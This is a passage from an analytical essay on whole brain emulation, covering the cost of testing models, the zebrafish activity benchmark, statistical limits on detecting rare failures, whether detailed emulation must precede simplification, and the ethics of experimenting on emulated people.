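These figures, also from the essay's appendix, assume that each measurement takes about half an hour of microscope time and $30 to $100 in running costs, and that the neurons take one to three months to mature. The arithmetic is correct, since a microscope running day and night can make about 17,000 measurements a year, so 60 microscopes can make about a million a year.

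The essay doesn't estimate how many measurements the rules require, and the number could be anywhere in the table. Suppose researchers need to test 100 cell types with 10 patterns of stimulation, under 10 chemical conditions and at 10 points in time. That makes 100,000 combinations, or a million measurements if they test each one ten times. With 1,000 cell types and 100 patterns, the total rises to 100 million. It would be higher still if a neuron's response to two chemicals together couldn't be predicted from its response to each one alone.

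Researchers could also derive the rules by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. According to the essay, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. If a physical measurement costs $100, a million simulated ones would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, though better algorithms could reduce this. With either method, researchers might pay most of the cost only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes, according to the essay. But genes also affect how people's neurons learn, so some individuals might need further experiments.

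### Predicting the activity of a zebrafish's brain

In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set up a public test of models that predict activity across nearly a whole vertebrate brain. They recorded 71,721 neurons in one larval zebrafish for two hours while it watched nine kinds of visual display. The fish could move its tail while its head was held still, and some of the displays responded to its attempts to swim. The microscope imaged the whole brain once every 0.9 seconds.

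A model receives either the last 4 readings (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and must predict the next 32 (about 30 seconds). Its score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and recorded activity. For eight of the displays, modellers train on the first 70% of the recording, use the next 10% to choose between models, and test on the last 20%. They use the ninth display only for testing.

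A model can do well on this test without capturing any of the ways in which neurons affect each other. In the first results, with four minutes of history, a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as the more elaborate ones. With four seconds of history, a baseline that repeated each neuron's average response to the current display was hard to beat. At the end of the 30 seconds, only 53 of 120 model runs did better.

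Automated searches have since produced the best results. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite prediction programs repeatedly, building on those that scored well. Given four seconds of history, one of the resulting programs beat every earlier model at all horizons except the next reading. A second program, tuned for that case, beat them there too. Each took less than two hours to train on one small GPU, while the best earlier model needed 36 hours on 16 much larger ones.

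Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports that the best model designed by people predicted the next reading with an error of 0.0182, as did his own automated system. The program that Aygün and colleagues found had an error of 0.0176, which is only 3% lower. Nobody knows how much further the error could fall, because the brain is partly random and the recording doesn't include neuromodulators or what the fish smelled and felt.

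The mean absolute error can also favor models that predict too little activity. Suppose a neuron is silent in 98% of readings and has an activity of 1 in the other 2%. A model that always predicts silence has an error of 0.02. A model that predicts the right number of bursts at the right size, but always one reading late, has an error of 0.04, because it misses every burst and adds a false one. The late model scores worse even though it imitates the neuron far better. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure barely tests whether the predicted activity has realistic statistics, and suggest adding other measures, such as how strongly activity fluctuates at each frequency.

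The benchmark is good at detecting models that mispredict the next few seconds in familiar conditions. It can't detect a missing process that takes longer than a two-hour session, and it can only weakly detect one that takes longer than four minutes. The models' errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a part of the fish's brain that probably contributes to learning and memory.

### Disturbing the model

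If a model has learned the wrong mechanism, it should respond wrongly when someone interferes with its parts. To test this, researchers need a system whose mechanism they know. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. They recorded the 36 units at the centre of its visual circuit for 400 seconds in total, under four patterns of motion. They then used an automated search like that of Aygün and colleagues to look for programs that predicted the activity under three of the patterns, and kept the fourth for testing.

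The best program from an unrestricted search had just over a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods on new data from the three familiar patterns, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth. The researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect the others. In the true circuit, one group of units responds to signals from an earlier group. The program made little use of those signals and predicted the later group's activity mostly from that group's own recent activity. This shortcut works as long as the stripes keep moving in a familiar way. When the researchers pushed the units to an extreme state and let them recover, the program produced oscillations that the true circuit doesn't have.

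A second search used a list of which units connect, but not the strengths of those connections. Its best program recovered most of the correct strengths, including which connections excite and which inhibit. The program's error in the effects of one unit on another was over 30 times smaller, and its error after the disturbance was over five times smaller. This is good evidence that wiring data can rule out shortcuts, but the case was easy because the list of connections was complete, the researchers could record every unit and the measurements had no noise.

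The same study shows that a prediction test can also reject the right model. When the researchers ran the true equations without the signals from the eye, the activity died away and the predictions were worse than using each unit's recent average. A real recording always lacks some of the brain's inputs, so a modeller who compares only prediction errors could discard a correct circuit in favour of a crude average.

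Disturbances reveal errors only in the parts disturbed, and only over the period that follows. Silencing every pair of neurons in the zebrafish recording, one pair per second, would take 81 years. A brief disturbance also doesn't test learning. To test a model's slow processes, an experimenter could give animals a drug that blocks a neuromodulator, train them on a task, and compare what they remember a week later with what the model predicts. Most models couldn't be tested this way because they have no variable for the drug to change.

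### Testing behaviour

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a version for animals, the embodied Turing test, in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A model passes if its behaviour, in a robot or a simulated body, is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees.

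The test would expose some errors that predictions from recorded data can't, because the model's own movements determine its next sensory input. The test also covers the whole path from the senses to the muscles, so it can reveal a fault anywhere along that path.

But a simulated animal can behave realistically when almost nothing inside the model matches the real animal's brain. The simulated zebrafish reproduces the mix of swims and turns that real fish make when they watch moving stripes. The centre of its circuit has 36 units, while researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in the real fish. A judge who watched only this reflex couldn't tell that nearly all the brain was missing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a virtual rat that learned rich behaviour by trial and error, which doesn't require copying any rat's brain.

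A generic beaver that builds good dams would also pass, even if it had no real beaver's memories. Friends and relatives could judge a copy of a particular person by asking about shared memories. They could catch large errors, but they might miss a slow drift in personality or attribute it to the person's unusual situation.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should also be indistinguishable from the brain's, to within the measured differences between individuals. The 36-unit fish would fail this test if the comparison covered the whole brain. The allowance for individual differences makes sense for a model of brains in general, but it is too generous for a copy of one person, because a model that differed from that person as much as a stranger does would pass. A copy would need a stricter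 limit, based on how much the same person varies from one occasion to the next.

Each of these tests covers some of what the others miss. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. They call for a framework that combines predictions of activity with embodied behaviour and controlled disturbances.

### Why a model can't match the exact activity

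A very strict standard, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* takes from Sandberg and Bostrom, would require a model to predict the state of the brain and body at all future times within some fixed error. Chaos makes this standard impossible to meet for long.

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially until it is as large as the normal variation in the activity. Suppose it doubles every 50 milliseconds:

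error after t seconds = starting error × 2^(t/0.05)

An error of one part in a million then takes one second to become as large as the signal itself. If the modeller measures the starting state a million times more accurately, the prediction stays good for only one second longer. To predict all 30 seconds, the starting error would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, but ordinary 64-bit numbers have a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. The doubling time is an assumption, but a longer one would only delay the problem. In Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation, changing a single spike altered the whole firing pattern within half a second.

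A perfect physical copy of a brain would also diverge from the original, because its synapses would release transmitter at slightly different random moments. A test that rejected every model with a different trajectory would therefore reject a perfect emulation.

Modellers have to compare statistics instead. They can run both systems many times from the same state and check whether neurons fire equally often, whether the same neurons tend to fire together, and whether both systems make each choice equally often. These comparisons can miss errors too. Suppose a person answers yes to each of two questions half of the time, and always gives the same answer to both. A model that tosses a separate coin for each question would also answer yes to each about half of the time, but its two answers would often differ. The modeller would find this error only by comparing the answers in pairs, and a brain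 has far too many possible combinations to check them all.

Testing is also difficult because nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state. An experimenter can show an animal the same picture a thousand times, but can't rerun a month of its life. Current scanning methods would destroy a human brain, so the original person would have no later behaviour to compare with the emulation's.

If a detailed emulation already exists, a modeller can test a simplified one against it, restarting the detailed emulation as many times as the test needs. But this shows only whether the simplification lost something that the detailed emulation had. If both have fixed synapses, their results will match in a test of long-term learning, because neither of them learns.

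### How many tests would rule out a rare failure

If a simplified model fails in a fraction p of situations, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A modeller who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If each test covers three seconds, a 16-hour waking day contains 19,200 such periods, so the model could fail 57 times a day. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million, or one failure every 52 days, takes three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the modeller needs about 4.7 million tests in total to show the same thing.

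Three million tests may be affordable if they are short. The table assumes that the correct answers come from a detailed emulation running in real time, and it uses the LessWrong essay's figures of 20,000 H100s at $2 per hour each, which come to $40,000 an hour.

| Length of each test | Emulated time for 3 million tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 104 days | $100 million |
| 1 hour | 340 years | $120 billion |
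| 1 day | 8,200 years | $2.9 trillion |
| 30 days | 246,000 years | $86 trillion |

Running many emulations in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total compute needed. So a modeller could put a tight bound on the rate of rare failures within a few seconds of behaviour, but not on the rate of rare failures of learning over a month. Compute limits the distillation of months of behaviour in the same way.

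The rule also requires independent tests, and a long recording contains fewer of them than it seems to. In the zebrafish benchmark, each 30-second test period overlaps almost completely with the next, and the eight familiar displays provide fewer than 50 non-overlapping periods. Even if a model predicted all of these perfectly, its true failure rate could still be about 6% under the rule. Recording 71,721 neurons doesn't add independent tests, because they were all recorded in the same brain at the same time.

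The tests must also come from the same mixture of situations that the model will later face. A million tests during calm conversation put no upper limit on how often the model fails during a panic attack, and parameters that had no visible effect before can start to matter when conditions change. Even then, if panic takes up one in 100,000 of a person's three-second periods, a thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

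A modeller can find failures more efficiently by choosing difficult cases. One way is to train several surrogates and test them where their predictions disagree, which works unless they all make the same mistake. But once the modeller has chosen the tests, the 3/n bound no longer applies to the failure rate in ordinary life. If the modeller adds the failures to the training data, they can no longer serve as tests, and new test cases are needed to learn whether the repair worked.

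### When physical models need fewer tests

The 3/n rule uses no information about how the model works inside. A modeller who knows how a physical model works can test its parts separately. For example, the rate at which a potassium channel opens depends mainly on the voltage. A neuron's voltage rarely leaves the range from −100 to +50 millivolts, so about 150 measurements, one per millivolt, cover nearly every voltage the channel will encounter. The same equation for the opening rate then applies to every channel of that type, in every neuron and every situation.

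There is no such short list for a network that replaces a whole neuron. The neuron has 1,278 inputs, each of which can carry a spike or not, so it can receive any of about 10³⁸⁵ patterns in a single millisecond. The network may respond correctly to most of them because the patterns have a lot in common, but the modeller can test only a tiny fraction of them.

If the equations for the parts and the connections between them are right, the behaviour of the whole follows, even in situations that nobody has tested. This is an advantage only if the parts behave in the whole as they did in isolation. If a modeller takes 150 accurate measurements of a potassium channel without a neuromodulator that alters it, the resulting equation will be wrong for a brain that contains the neuromodulator. The physical model and a surrogate trained on it would then fail in the same situations.

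The advantage also shrinks when the modeller chooses parameters because they make the output look right. One program that Aygün and colleagues tested on the zebrafish benchmark has a Hodgkin-Huxley equation for every neuron. But a learned function adjusts each equation's parameters based on the neuron's recent activity, and another network corrects the results to account for the other neurons. The voltages and channels have physical names, but nobody measured them in the fish, so the equations give no reason to trust the program in an untested situation. On the benchmark, it did about as well as ordinary forecasting methods and didn't beat the best earlier model.

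Physical models of long-term plasticity are currently in a similar position. Their variables represent synaptic strengths that an experimenter could in principle measure, but the rules for changing those strengths are curves fitted to data from a few laboratory protocols. Until someone measures how synapses change over the full range of conditions in a brain, a modeller would have to test the whole emulation to find out whether it learns correctly, and each test could take weeks.

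## Whether emulation would come before simplification

With a faithful emulation, a modeller could train simpler models, test them against the original and restart it as often as needed. Nobody has one, so anyone who simplifies a brain model today has much less to go on. The first human emulation might therefore need an enormous amount of compute, and people might learn how to make it cheap only afterwards. The argument for this order has three premises:

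1. To build an emulation, researchers need a scan of the brain and the rules by which its parts change. They don't need to understand what the whole brain does.
2. To put a non-physical replacement into a brain model safely, a modeller has to know what the replaced part does, or have a faithful model of it to learn from.
3. A running emulation supplies both, because a modeller can remove any detail, run the emulation again and see what changes.

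### How well the premises hold up

Sandberg and Bostrom make the first premise a central hypothesis of their roadmap. Their example is a theory that the brain binds features into a single concept by making neurons fire in rhythm. If the theory is true, an emulation with correct neurons and synapses will produce the rhythm even if its builders don't know the theory. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that researchers need some theory to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of what the brain does at a higher level to test the result.

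They also point out that coarser descriptions of the brain take less compute but more understanding. Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but no computer could simulate every molecule in a brain. A program that did the same job as a brain region might need very little compute, but nobody knows how to write it. A builder who doesn't understand the brain well enough to use a coarser description therefore has to use more compute on a finer one.

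Sandberg and Bostrom write that early emulations may need lower-level simulation than later ones, because there may not yet be enough experience or test systems to show which elements are necessary. Two participants in their workshop thought that an early emulation might need some elements at the level of protein complexes, while most of a mature one could run as a spiking network or an electrophysiological model. Their roadmap estimates that tracking the locations of protein complexes throughout the brain takes 10³⁰ FLOP/s and that electrophysiology takes 10²². If an early emulation needed the finer level everywhere, simplifying it later would reduce the compute by a factor of a hundred million. But this would be a physical simplification, since the mature emulation would still have neurons with voltages or spikes.

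The second premise isn't in the roadmap, and it depends heavily on the word "safely". Researchers trained the model of mouse visual cortex on living mice, without an emulation, but nobody could put it back into a brain. Researchers can also learn some of the details that matter from living brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style. This shows that the enzyme has an effect, but not whether a simpler calculation could replace it. For single neurons, modellers already have detailed models to learn from. The premise is most convincing for whole regions, where they have neither a detailed model nor a good account of what the region does.

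Sandberg and Bostrom do support the third premise. They list mechanisms that a brain emulation might need besides ordinary synapses, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and the growth of new neurons. They expect early emulations "and their precursors" to help researchers find out how much each one matters. But researchers can test only the mechanisms that the emulation includes. If its builders left one out and the emulation behaves wrongly, removing further details won't show what is missing.

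### The price of removing details

At the central figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 20,000 H100s and $40,000 an hour, one human emulation costs $960,000 per simulated day in real time. Suppose the emulation has 30 details that might be unnecessary, and a modeller runs it once for each set of details removed:

| Details removed at once | Runs | One day each | 30 days each | 180 days each |
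|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | $29 million | $864 million | $5.2 billion |
| Two | 435 | $418 million | $12.5 billion | $75 billion |
| Three | 4,060 | $3.9 billion | $117 billion | $702 billion |

The 30 details can be combined in about a billion ways. Running each combination for one day would cost about a thousand trillion dollars, so nobody will test them all.

The last two columns matter because many effects take weeks or months to appear. If a detail affects only how memories settle over half a year, a one-day run will probably make it look unnecessary. According to the essay, the same machine could plausibly run at up to five times real time, which would divide every price in the table by five. Half-year tests of 30 individual details would then cost about $1 billion and take 36 days if 600,000 chips ran them in parallel.

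The number 30 is only for illustration. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 known neuromodulators. If each counted as a separate detail, one-day tests would cost $192 million for testing each detail alone and $19 billion for testing every pair.

One run per version may also be too few, because two runs of the same emulation differ by chance. Suppose the emulation's mood the next morning has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, and removing a detail lowers the average by half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a modeller needs about 63 runs with the detail and 63 without it. Testing 30 details against one shared set of intact runs would take 1,953 runs and cost $1.9 billion. Detecting effects that occur many times a day takes far fewer runs.

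A modeller can avoid most of the pair tests by removing details one at a time and restoring a detail only if its removal causes a failure. If each of two mechanisms can make up for the loss of the other, the modeller removes the first, finds that removing the second now causes a failure, and keeps the second. This takes only 30 runs, but they can't run in parallel. With half-year tests, they would take almost 15 years in real time, or three years at five times real time. The result also depends on the order of removal, so the modeller should first try to remove the details that take the most compute.

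Some details will seem necessary only because the modeller tuned the rest of the emulation with them in place. A fair test therefore includes refitting the other parameters after each removal, and each refit takes more runs.

The savings would vary greatly from one detail to another, because the number of chips needed depends mainly on memory. A detail that adds one 16-bit number to each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes up 340 terabytes. Storing that requires 4,250 chips, which cost $74 million a year. If a one-day test showed that the emulation didn't need that number, the savings would cover the cost of the test in five days. A detail that adds one number to each neuron fills only about two chips. Removing it would save almost no compute, although researchers could then avoid measuring it in the next brain they scan.

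Removing details produces a simpler model, but still a physical one. To get a non-physical model, a modeller would still have to train a replacement on the emulation's activity, as in distillation. The removal tests would show what the replacement has to take into account. For example, if removing dopamine changes how a region learns, the network that replaces the region needs a dopamine input.

All these prices assume an emulation that is already fairly simple. The 20,000 chips are enough only for neurons with five compartments, event-driven synapses and moderate pruning. If nobody knew which details mattered, a cautious builder would include many more. At 10²² FLOP/s, the arithmetic alone would take 150 million H100s, and the essay uses a forecast of only 100 million H100-equivalents for the entire world at the end of 2027. One simulated day would cost $7.2 billion, and testing 30 details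 one at a time would cost $215 billion. So the experiments are cheap only if the emulation contains little unnecessary detail, in which case removing details saves less.

### Cases where simplification has to come first

At the finest levels of detail, modellers will have to simplify before anyone can run a whole brain. The essay's appendix describes a 2025 simulation by Thomas Bartol and colleagues that tracked about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, the small bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Simulating this one spine in real time would take about 864,000 cores, and a human brain has 170 trillion synapses.

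However, a modeller can simplify a synapse by learning from a detailed model of one synapse, without a whole-brain emulation. Beniaguev and colleagues likewise trained their surrogate using a detailed model of only one neuron. The second and third premises therefore apply to each part separately. Simplified models of synapses and neurons can come before the first whole-brain emulation, but safe replacements for regions would probably have to wait for a faithful model of at least those regions.

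Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap fits this order better than the simple version of the argument does. It lists finding the right level of detail as a milestone on the way to emulation. They propose to find that level by trial and error, comparing models of small neural systems at several resolutions with the biological originals. They consider the retina a promising place to start because it is accessible, well studied and not too complex.

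How much pressure there will be to simplify early depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios from his own guesses about three requirements: enough compute, a way to scan a brain, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Compute came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of data on computer performance, neuroscience came last most often, in 51% of scenarios, and compute in only 32%. The percentages are clearly too fragile to rely on, but the scenarios themselves are useful:

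- If neuroscience comes last, computers will have had time to improve beyond what an emulation needs. People could run many emulations from the start, so removal experiments would be affordable and there would be little pressure to simplify beforehand.
- If compute comes last, the first emulation will be barely affordable, at between $1 million and $1 billion. Thirty copies in parallel would cost up to $30 billion, and any simplification found earlier would bring the first emulation forward.

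Sandberg's model leaves out this second effect. For each scenario, it uses the coarsest level of detail that works and calculates when a project could afford it, as if the builders already knew which level that was. Builders who didn't know would have to wait for enough compute to run a more detailed simulation, or else do some of the simplifying first.

Missing data could also reverse the order. Asimov Press describes setting the parameters of neuron models as the central challenge, ahead of computing or storing them. Optical microscopes can record about a million cells 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times per second would produce about 17 trillion measurements per second, 860,000 times as many. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) treats tiny probes that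 could collect such data inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors in whether emulation succeeds.

If researchers can't measure how some part of the brain behaves, they may train a network to fill the gap, using whatever behaviour they can observe. The first working model of a human brain would then be partly non-physical, because its builders lacked data rather than because they had found a safe way to save compute. Such a model might act like the original person for half a minute but drift away over days, as its trained parts learned from experience differently from the parts they replaced.

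### Learning from small animals first

Researchers can begin removing details without a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues plan to start with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, a strategy they call "detail-first". They expect success in these animals to guide and help justify the much larger investments that mammals require.

The compute for such experiments would cost little. If a fruit fly emulation runs on one GPU at $2 an hour, a simulated day costs $48, which is 20,000 times less than for a human emulation. Testing 30 details one at a time for a day each would cost $1,440, and testing all 435 pairs would cost about $21,000. Testing every pair for half a year would cost less than $4 million.

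The data cost far more. Asimov Press estimates that a programme for brains with fewer than a million neurons would cost around $100 million, and expects an accurate emulation of such a brain in three to eight years. The Allen Institute gave the same range in May 2026, but both estimates draw on the same survey, so this is hardly independent support. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Asimov Press calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

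A small animal can also be used to test memory. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an invertebrate before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal was trained to. A modeller could then remove details one by one to see which ones the trained response depends on. Current fly models are far from this. In the 2024 model that reproduced feeding, most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the response, and the model couldn't learn.

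Not all the results will carry over to people. If a detail matters in flies, a modeller has good reason to include it in a model of a mouse, but a detail that doesn't matter in flies might still matter in a human cortex, which has cell types that flies lack. Small animals can also have mechanisms of their own. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a 2008 discovery that *C. elegans* uses protons as a signal in its defecation rhythm. They think it possible, but not established, that something similar happens in brains.

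A mouse emulation would be a much better guide, and it would probably still come well before a human one. By Asimov Press's figures, simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neuron models takes about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000, so removal experiments on mice would need roughly a thousandth of the compute. If they worked, the first human emulation could leave out many details from the beginning. The original argument's order, with a detailed emulation before a simplified one, would then hold for mice but only partly for people. Researchers would still need human emulations to learn about anything that mice lack, such as language, and about how much of a person's synaptic detail makes that person different from others.

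### Brain-inspired AI as an earlier result

Research on emulation could also produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, anyone who reached a high-level understanding of the brain could probably use that understanding to build AI. Partial success might be enough, for example if engineers could efficiently simulate a small cortical circuit and its learning rules, and use the simulation as a general learning system.

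An AI developer can use a single piece of the brain's design, while an emulation needs nearly all the pieces. Suppose an emulation depends on ten discoveries, and researchers have an independent 50% chance of making each one by a certain date. They would then have a 99.9% chance of making at least one but only a 0.1% chance of making all ten. The developer also doesn't have to copy a mechanism accurately. A learning rule that works well in a machine is useful to the developer even if human synapses follow a slightly different one.

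*Against Whole Brain Emulation* makes a related objection, calling the idea that people will scan a brain and run it before other routes to machine intelligence become viable "an extreme position". It argues that it is much more reasonable to look to the brain for clues. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's reply that nobody can predict how long the other routes will take, but that reply concerns whether emulation would come before AI, not before simplification.

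Neuroscience has so far contributed less to AI than this objection might suggest. The appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major ideas in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It lists a strong influence on two, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a weak influence on five, and none on 13. Claude also wrote most of this appendix, and others might sort some of the ideas differently. These ideas also come from a period when researchers knew little about how the brain learns, so this history may not be a good guide to what would happen if researchers came close to an emulation.

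Brain-inspired AI would be a very loose non-physical simplification. It might match a person's abilities, which is what Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for, but it wouldn't be a copy of anyone and couldn't replace a region in an emulation. Its arrival therefore wouldn't affect the second premise, but it might remove much of the reason to keep working on emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect some of the scientific and economic motives for emulation to vanish once human-level AI exists. The essay makes the stronger claim that even distilled emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI built for the same work. The remaining demand would come from people who wanted a copy of a particular person, which is the hardest case to simplify.

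### How much advanced AI could shorten the delay

If AI arrives first, it could speed up both emulation and the search for simplifications. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It might take six months if nearly everything succeeded at the first attempt. AI could trace neurons through brain images and design better experiments, but it can't make laboratory-grown neurons mature faster or shorten the weeks of chemical treatment that brain tissue needs before imaging. Schons, in his Asimov Press article, also doubts that gains from AI would multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

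Once an emulation exists, the search for simplifications needs no tissue, so AI could speed it up more than research that does. But at five times real time, a test covering half a year of simulated life would still take 36 days, and ten rounds of such tests, each based on the results of the last, would take about a year. Better choices of what to test would reduce the number of rounds. Modellers would also have to run the detailed emulation through each situation only once, or a few times to allow for chance, and simpler candidates might run faster.

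A delay of a year or so might not matter much. In the forecast the essay uses, the world's stock of AI chips grows from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, which would allow over five times as many emulations without any simplification. The delay would matter more to someone who wanted emulations to do ordinary work. The essay compares a skilled worker at $200 an hour with an emulation at $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of experience, so emulated work would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper to match the human wage.

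AI could also remove the need to emulate first by finding out what brain regions do. The second premise allows for this, since a modeller who knows a part's function doesn't need an emulation to learn from. An AI that used a wiring diagram to work out something comparable to the 6502 chip's list of instructions could skip the compute-heavy emulation stage. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a region of a mammal's brain.

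### Experiments on an emulated person

If an emulation of a human brain is conscious, removing parts of it to see what happens is an experiment on a person. Sandberg and Bostrom list subjective experience among their possible criteria for a successful emulation, but leave open how anyone would establish it. Experimenters would therefore have to decide how to treat the emulation without knowing whether it can suffer.

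Half-year tests of 30 details would take 15 years of simulated life, and testing all 435 pairs would take 214 years. Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost but not the number of years lived. The most informative runs could also be the worst to live through, because a modeller learns that a detail matters when removing it makes something go wrong. The essay warns that even an emulation meant to be accurate could turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane". After each test, the modeller would have to delete that version of the person, store it or keep paying to run it.

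Even an intact emulation might suffer. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days, so an emulation needs a reasonable body and surroundings for all but short tests. If its builders attached a standard spinal cord instead of scanning the original, the emulated person might be essentially paralysed for months while the brain and cord adapted to each other.

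The person whose brain was scanned could agree to the experiments in advance, but a copy might change its mind once it was undergoing them. Modellers could reduce the problem by testing single regions, which are less likely to have experiences of their own, or by limiting runs to a few seconds, but both methods would miss effects on the whole person over months. Modellers could also use emulated animals, although Sandberg and Bostrom think concern for animal welfare might one day extend to them too.

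If laws or research ethics ruled out removal experiments on human emulations, the third premise would be false for the human brain even if the experiments were technically possible. Modellers would then have to rely on what they had learned from animals and from separate regions, and human emulations could still need a lot of compute long after the first one ran.
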